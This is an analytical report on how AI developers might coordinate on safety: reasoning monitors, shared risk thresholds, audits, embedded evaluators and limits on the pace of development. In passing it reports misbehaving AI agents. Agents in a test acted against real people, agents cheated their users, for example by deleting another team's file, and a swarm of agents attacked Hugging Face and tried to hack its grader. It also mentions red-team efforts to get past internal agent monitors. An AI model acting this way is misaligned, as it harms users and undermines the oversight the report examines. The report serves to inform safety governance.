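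Developers that wanted to make a joint promise would have to agree on how informative their models' reasoning must remain, how to test whether it does, and how much warning a company must give before changing its methods. Publishing a monitor would not settle any of this. A monitor that reads reasoning becomes less useful to everyone as the reasoning becomes less informative, however good its software is.

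### Measures that protect their adopter at once

A company can stop its own agents from escaping a test without waiting for its rivals to do the same. UK AISI faced this problem in 2026, when AI agents in one of its hacking tests used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

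These changes made the institute's tests safer whether or not anyone else copied them. The institute does not sell models, so it had less to lose by pausing than a company might, but a company also has customers and a reputation to protect.

Developers can also fix their own models without waiting for rivals. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested several versions, including an early one with OpenAI's separate filters for biological requests switched off. That version rarely refused to help with evading biological screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. OpenAI released the model 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

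The repair gave GPT-6.2 Astra a second layer of protection, since the versions with full safeguards had already been refusing these requests. OpenAI could add that layer alone, but it could not stop someone from asking another company's model, so a measure that works fully for the company that adopts it can still leave the public exposed.

Stopping agents from cheating is more likely to benefit a company that acts alone, because the first person an agent cheats is often its own user. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A business that switches to a more honest agent avoids such losses immediately, even if every other agent on the market keeps cheating.

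Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, running each scenario five times. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures measure how models behave, not which safety tools their developers have adopted. Google has built an auditing tool on Petri, yet its own models range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The differences could come from how Google trained each model, how capable it is, or how much effort went into fixing this fault. Until Gray Swan published its results, customers may have struggled to tell which agents cheated least, which would have given developers less commercial reason to fix the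 problem.

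## Can developers share a risk threshold without agreeing on one?

Suppose two developers download the same free test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The test has 100 tasks, and each company's model completes 62 of them. One company launches its model the following week, and the other spends two months adding safeguards.

Two companies whose models get the same score may act differently because they chose different cutoffs, such as 70 and 60. Companies with the same cutoff can also act differently. A hundred tasks are only a sample of what a model might do, so a score of 62 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 52% and 71%. If both companies use a cutoff of 70, one may go by its best estimate, 62, and launch. The other may launch only if it is confident that the true rate is below 70%, so it would hold back because the range extends to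 about 71%.

They may also disagree about safeguards. Suppose both will launch only if fewer than 5% of dangerous requests get useful help. One company expects its filters to stop 95% of these requests, so it estimates that about 3% will get useful help. The other expects attackers to get 40% past similar filters, and estimates about 25%.

To share a threshold, developers have to agree on the cutoff, the margin for error, how much to rely on safeguards, and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities during testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out those capabilities than the developer put into assessing the risk. Whoever publishes a test can recommend how to settle each of these points, but other developers don't have to follow the recommendations.

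### How three companies set their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's framework each list dangerous levels of capability and the precautions each level requires. The table summarises their thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research.

| Company and risk | What triggers it | Who decides | What must follow |
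|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, or replaces scarce experts in making new ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Filters, access controls and security, extended to more uses for new weapons |
| Google DeepMind, biological | Model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Appropriate governance function" | Safety case before public release, and adequate security for the weights |
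| OpenAI, biological | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make highly dangerous new ones, or makes a threat without human help | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has set adequate standards |
| Anthropic, AI research | Model can replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Monitoring of development work, alignment tests and ambitious security projects |
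| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI substantially accelerates progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | "Appropriate governance function" | Safety case before public release or risky internal use, and adequate security for the weights |
| OpenAI, AI research | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | High: security controls. Critical: halt development until it has set adequate standards |

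Each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, welcomes several of Google DeepMind's latest changes but calls the governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it.

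The biological thresholds look alike, but each company measures a model's help against a different baseline. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. The older the baseline, the more help the same model appears to give. The companies also group the dangers differently. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, while OpenAI treats those as a subject for further research.

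Each company defines its threshold for automated research relative to its own research. A model that could replace every researcher at one company might fall short at another whose researchers do harder work. The companies also define the speed-up differently. If AI made progress three times as fast at all three companies, that would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the increase was "substantial".

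Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models, while Anthropic measures growth in overall capabilities. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together make ninefold growth. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, producing 81-fold growth. No published formula converts such growth into the time between two OpenAI models.

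The companies have also treated uncertainty differently. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That uncertainty and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led the company to slow development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, counts the research threshold as crossed only if the company determines that it has been. Under the rule OpenAI applied to Astra, Anthropic's uncertainty in November about Claude Mythos 5.2 might have been enough to trigger precautions.

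Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it has time to respond before a model reaches them. But its decision about what risk to accept depends partly on its competitors. It reasons that releasing a model adds little danger if another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. If two companies both followed this rule, each could point to the other's weak safeguards, and both could come to accept a risk they had once considered unacceptable, even though neither model had become safer.

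The frameworks do agree in places. For a model that can fully automate AI research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend security at roughly RAND's SL4 standard, one step below the strictest. Each set this out in its own document, which suggests that developers can come close to a shared threshold by reading and copying one another. But neither company has committed itself to the standard. Anthropic only recommends it for the industry, and Google DeepMind stresses that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take it on.

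A copied threshold can also stop matching the original when one developer revises its wording. If a rival had adopted Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons word for word in April 2026, the two would have differed by the end of May, when Anthropic revised its own.

### Could every developer use the same number?

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models be compared by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. This measure does not depend on any company's staff or choice of test. Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' reasoning.

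He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not propose that range as the limit. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

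One difficulty is that companies divide text differently into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Developers usually report a model's average error per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average error. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 910 units. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their average errors are 0.70 and 0.50. Only the second model would appear to have passed a limit of 0.60.

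Developers could solve this by comparing total error on the same passages, provided that none of their models had seen them in training. They would find it harder to account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves that stage out. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity but very different abilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers the measure an excellent research tool and wants to work with other developers on shared measures.

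Developers can publish their progress without an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Pachocki published OpenAI's record even though it would help competitors see where the company stood, and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later "in kind". But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company used its own data and units. To set a common limit, the companies would have to agree on a unit, a number and what happens when a company reaches it.

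### What laws and earlier pledges add

A government could settle these questions for every developer, but so far lawmakers have mostly told companies to write down their own answers. Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by its scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Companies therefore share a definition of the harm to prevent, but the law does not specify which test to use or what score is too high. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks.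 Illinois's SB 315 is similar and adds annual independent audits from 2028, though an auditor who checks a company against its own framework is applying that company's threshold.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes much the same approach. It asks each signatory to define levels of risk in terms of what its models can do, and to justify its criteria for accepting a risk. The AI Act itself presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. But these numbers determine which developers have to comply, not when they have to stop.

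Legal backing still makes a company's own threshold more believable. California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework, so rivals have more reason to expect the developer to follow it. But the risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

Sixteen companies had already promised to set their own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The companies said they would publish frameworks describing these thresholds by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

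By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with safety frameworks, all of whom had signed the Seoul commitments. The other eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral, IBM and Samsung, were missing. Developers have found it harder to keep their commitment to stop than their commitment to publish a framework. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google DeepMind's rule allows it to treat a risk as acceptable because other companies' models are already dangerous.

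### Why a warning may not persuade a rival

Developers with identical thresholds would still act differently if they believed different evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab may gain ground in the race by persuading its rival to slow down, so the rival has reason to suspect it of exaggerating the danger.

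An example with invented numbers shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous. Its rival has a test that raises an alarm 90% of the time if the models are dangerous and 10% of the time if they are not. If the rival reports an alarm and the company trusts the report, its estimate rises to 69%. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival would have reported an alarm whatever the test found, its estimate rises only to 34%. If the company starts its safety project when its estimate reaches 50%, it would act in the first case but not the second.

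The paper finds that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning seem more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Suppose the rival in the example runs ten independent tests and reports only one alarm. Even if the models are harmless, at least one test will raise a false alarm 65% of the time. A company that knows how the rival chose its evidence will therefore raise its estimate only to 28%.

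According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A released tool can help with this, because a company that runs the same test on its own model no longer has to take its rival's word for the result. This works best if the two companies' models are about equally capable. If the warning came from tests on an unreleased model that is far more capable, the company may have nothing comparable to test.

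Credible evidence may still not be enough to make labs act. The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs keep their risk thresholds too high to act on because they fear losing their place in the race. Hysteresis means an outcome depends on past as well as present conditions. Suppose each of two companies would run a costly safety project at a 30% risk of disaster if its rival did the same, but would run it alone only at 70%. Both now put the risk at 50%. If neither has started the project, each waits for the other, although the same evidence would keep both going if they had already started.

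If both companies already believe the risk is 50%, a better test cannot solve this problem, because they need to know that they will start together. Either company could lower its own threshold to 50% and publish it, and the other would start too if it believed this. But the company that lowered its threshold first would have to accept the danger of being left behind, and that danger is why it set its threshold at 70%.

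### The case against a single threshold

A shared threshold could also be a mistake if developers chose it too soon. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy revision that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a safety margin a developer should leave below a threshold. Google DeepMind also expects its risk assessments to involve some subjective judgement. An early agreement might give a poor measure more authority than it deserves, and a threshold that needed twenty signatures could be hard to change.

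If a shared threshold is wrong, every developer makes the same mistake. Suppose each of three developers has a 20% chance of setting its threshold dangerously high. If they choose independently, the chance that all three do so is less than 1%, and the chance that at least one does is 49%. If they share a threshold, both chances are 20%, so sharing makes it more likely that all three are wrong but less likely that any of them is.

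Which figure matters more depends on the danger. Three separate thresholds are worse if one careless developer is enough to cause harm, as when criminals can choose the least protected model. They are better if one cautious developer can discover a danger and convince the others in time. Real developers read one another's frameworks and use similar tests, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Having several thresholds therefore probably protects the public less than these figures imply.

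Different thresholds also let developers learn from one another. After OpenAI tightened its rules in August, it reported that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A company with a higher threshold could use that figure to plan for the same precautions. But developers learn this way only if they publish what their precautions achieved and what resources they required.

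Developers could keep some of this variety by agreeing on a minimum and leaving each company free to be stricter. They could also agree on who judges the evidence instead of on a number. Anthropic now asks developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of specifying a fixed list of controls, and admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make this argument and whether it is adequate, with different countries using similar standards of evidence. The companies would not need to agree on a formula in advance, but they would all have to accept the same judge, or a government would have to appoint one.

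## How could a developer know that its rivals are paying for safety too?

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model sometimes hides its mistakes, and its engineers ask for two months to fix this. The chief executive will agree if the company's closest rival is making the same effort. The rival says that it is, but the chief executive would want to check three things.

A developer would need to know whether a rival applies its safety measures to models that only the rival's own staff use. An unreleased OpenAI research prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A company could thoroughly test every product it releases and still not monitor its most dangerous model if only its staff use that model.

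A developer would also need to know how much computing power and staff time its rivals give to safety work. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing power to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* notes that Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had said the company was not keeping the pledge. Outsiders could not tell whether it was without seeing how OpenAI divided its computing power.

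The chief executive would also want to know whether a bad test result ever delays a launch. Outsiders see when a model comes out, but they rarely know when the company first meant to release it.

A safety tool's public code repository doesn't show a developer whether its rivals are paying for safety. It contains the tool's code, a history of edits and perhaps a count of downloads, but a download by one curious engineer looks the same as one by a team that tests every model. Companies run the tool on their own computers, so outsiders can't see which models they test, how often, or what managers do about the results. Outsiders know that xAI used Petri only because xAI chose to report it.

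Evidence that a rival is careful should reassure the chief executive less if a careless rival could easily produce it too. In the earlier game, when a safety measure costs 1, a developer should adopt it only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to do so. Suppose the developer's initial estimate is 50%. If 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would publish a reassuring report, seeing one raises the estimate to only 60%, still below the threshold. If an inspector would approve 90% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones, an approval raises the estimate to 90%.

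### Published reports

A developer pays for its own reports and decides which secrets go into them. It can describe things that no outsider could observe, such as tests on internal models or the reasons for a delay, but readers have to trust its account.

In its public risk report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are compatible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. But a rival that read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

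Companies can also revise their figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several test results for GPT-6 Astra after first publishing them on 3 September. Some changes made Astra look better and Anthropic's models look worse. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but a rival would need the underlying data to check them.

### Outside testing

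Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it, as Anthropic did with its competitors' models when it introduced Petri. The tester pays for the testing, and the developer gives away only what the tester can learn from using the model.

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and they may learn about capabilities that its competitors don't yet know about. METR published summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Funders committed about $71 million to METR's work in the six months to August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others also bear some of the expense, having given METR model access and tokens.

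A good test result is much stronger evidence about the model than about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists several limits of testing a finished model. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. The model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

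Even compulsory outside testing does not show what a developer would do about a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal that would require developers to have new models tested by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Rivals would know that each model was due for a test, but not whether anyone had acted on the result.

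### Audits

An auditor compares a company's claims with its internal records and systems. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail. METR agreed in November that the risk was low, which is more reassuring because it had been willing to object in May.

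Auditors can also attack a company's safeguards from the inside. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee ran another three-week exercise against OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Rivals could learn from them that each company monitored at least some of its internal agents, but not how much it spent on monitoring or whether a warning had ever stopped a project.

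Commercial auditors normally bill the company they examine, which gives them a reason not to offend it. They may also see trade secrets that a tester outside the company would not. These checks will probably become more common because Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

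Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the enthusiasm for auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to using audits to decide whether a model is safe, but it matters less to a developer that only wants to know whether its rival is bearing a similar burden. An auditor can count the hours of computing time a company used for safety tests, and the weeks it delayed a launch, without knowing how much danger remains.

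### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can follow decisions as staff make them. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. He wants the evaluators to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic promised them permanent access, equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without its editorial control.

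Altman made a similar promise the same day, saying OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic gave them laptops and office space, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions of certain information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms appear in Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic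 дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

OpenAI followed two months later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements to Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Length | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
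| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Its own assessments, after redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and pre-approved staff | Two reports, after redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts | Results for released models only, after redactions |

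At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

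Some of the evaluators agree. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything more. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and did not get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

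If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

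What the evaluators examine matters to a rival as much as the access they get. OpenAI's four evaluators will study models during training and internal use, so they may be able to tell outsiders whether OpenAI's safeguards extend beyond its products. But their assignments, as OpenAI describes them, don't include finding out how much computing power safety work receives or whether bad results delay launches.

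Another problem is that the details that would best convince rival developers may also help them catch up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", but those developers are also the ones that need assurance.

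An evaluator that both companies trust could get round this by examining each company's secrets and telling its rival only whether that company is keeping its promises. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to do this. But it has different access and is studying different questions at each company, so its reports will not yet allow a direct comparison.

Such an evaluator would also be an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

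*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those people. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to step aside. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but these rules do not cover social ties.

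The objection is strongest if METR is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, because it has no power to do so. METR doesn't need that power to provide assurance. If Anthropic expelled METR's evaluators, METR could at least warn competitors, if it was free to announce the expulsion. The social ties are harder to dismiss, since a rival that suspects METR of favouring Anthropic will give less weight to its approval.

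Evaluators on site could also shorten the delay before others learn of a broken promise, and a shorter delay makes it easier for rivals to sustain pacing. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks later. Some promises cover too short a period for that kind of review. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research, according to EconoTimes. Someone with access to its internal tools could probably tell if it had skipped the wait, but customers could not.

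### Monitoring computing power

Frontier developers train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips. An inspector who could measure how those chips were used might be able to confirm that a company had stopped a training run, or that it was giving a promised share of its computing power to safety. But the inspector would have to know about every data centre the company used. They would also have to tell safety work from other work, and a chip testing a model for deception may look much like one serving customers.

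The inspector would also learn how large a company's training runs are and when they start. Anthropic says it cannot publish computing and training information, partly for commercial reasons. Cryptography may eventually let companies prove some facts about their computing without revealing the rest.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given answer came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, a company that had promised to use only models that had passed an inspection could prove that its answers came from one of them.

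To produce one of these proofs, a developer needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The developer could reduce this by proving only a random sample of answers. If an inspector picked one answer in every thousand, the proofs would add roughly 7% to 10% to the computing needed to run the model. But a developer could prove every answer it gave the inspector and still be running a secret model elsewhere. FlashProve also does not measure how much computing power goes into training or safety work.

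### Who can make a rival accept checks?

Verification methods can also be released as tools. FlashProve is free for anyone to use, and Transluce will describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that any evaluator can adopt. A developer that wants to prove its good behaviour no longer has to invent a method. But its rivals gain little assurance about one another until they submit to the same checks.

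Publishing a free tool for safety checks can still put pressure on a company that refuses them. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 50% likely to be careful. If checks are expensive, 30% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones might accept them. A refusal then lowers the developer's estimate only to 44%. If a free tool makes checks so cheap that 90% of careful companies and only 20% of careless ones accept them, a refusal lowers the estimate to 11%. Cheaper checks therefore make careless companies easier to identify, but they do not make those companies careful. A developer that learns its rival is probably careless also has less reason to slow down.

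On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the number of signatories as 1,224. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Reuters reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

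They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Signing therefore required very little of their employers. It shows that people at competing companies agree about what is missing, but not that any company would accept an inspector. If the signatories are right that competition prevents a slowdown, better safety tests alone will not produce one.

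Amodei now wants the law to require what Anthropic volunteered. In November, he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. A legal duty would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer expel its evaluators at will. Lawmakers would still have to decide who the evaluators should be. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government might be able to assess them itself, faster and more independently than a private industry that would have to start from scratch.

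## What agreements have AI developers tried to reach, and what has stood in the way?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted governments to help develop ways to control the speed of AI progress. By the end of September, leaders of four frontier developers had said publicly that progress should slow. Six companies had also signed a joint safety accord at the White House, but it does not limit how fast they can develop AI.

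Altman had been moving towards this position since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later told a podcast, Axios reports, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to protect itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming surge in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said surviving it would take a coordinated slowdown.

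### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is his alarm at the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

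He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Companies would keep training models in the meantime. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

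- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can provide assurance on its own by admitting embedded evaluators. An agreement among developers in democratic countries could provide commitments, joint adoption and shared thresholds. Amodei warns that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

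### How his rivals responded

Leaders of the three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

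Those details include nearly everything that would turn an endorsement into a commitment. None of the three statements, as Berkowitz quotes them, specifies a speed, a date or a test that a model must pass, so a developer could agree with all three and still launch its next model on schedule.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Giving up a share sale is a bigger sacrifice than praising an essay, but it does not slow AI training. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It had also just announced a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

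David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage) or an election stunt. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and some legislators wanted to act against the industry immediately.

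The challenge is a poor test of sincerity, because in an assurance problem even a sincere company may refuse to slow down alone. The companies' conduct still offers some evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay in November, for example, was a small step towards what Sacks had asked for.

Press reports also described safety talks among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Whether such talks are legal depends heavily on what the companies discuss.

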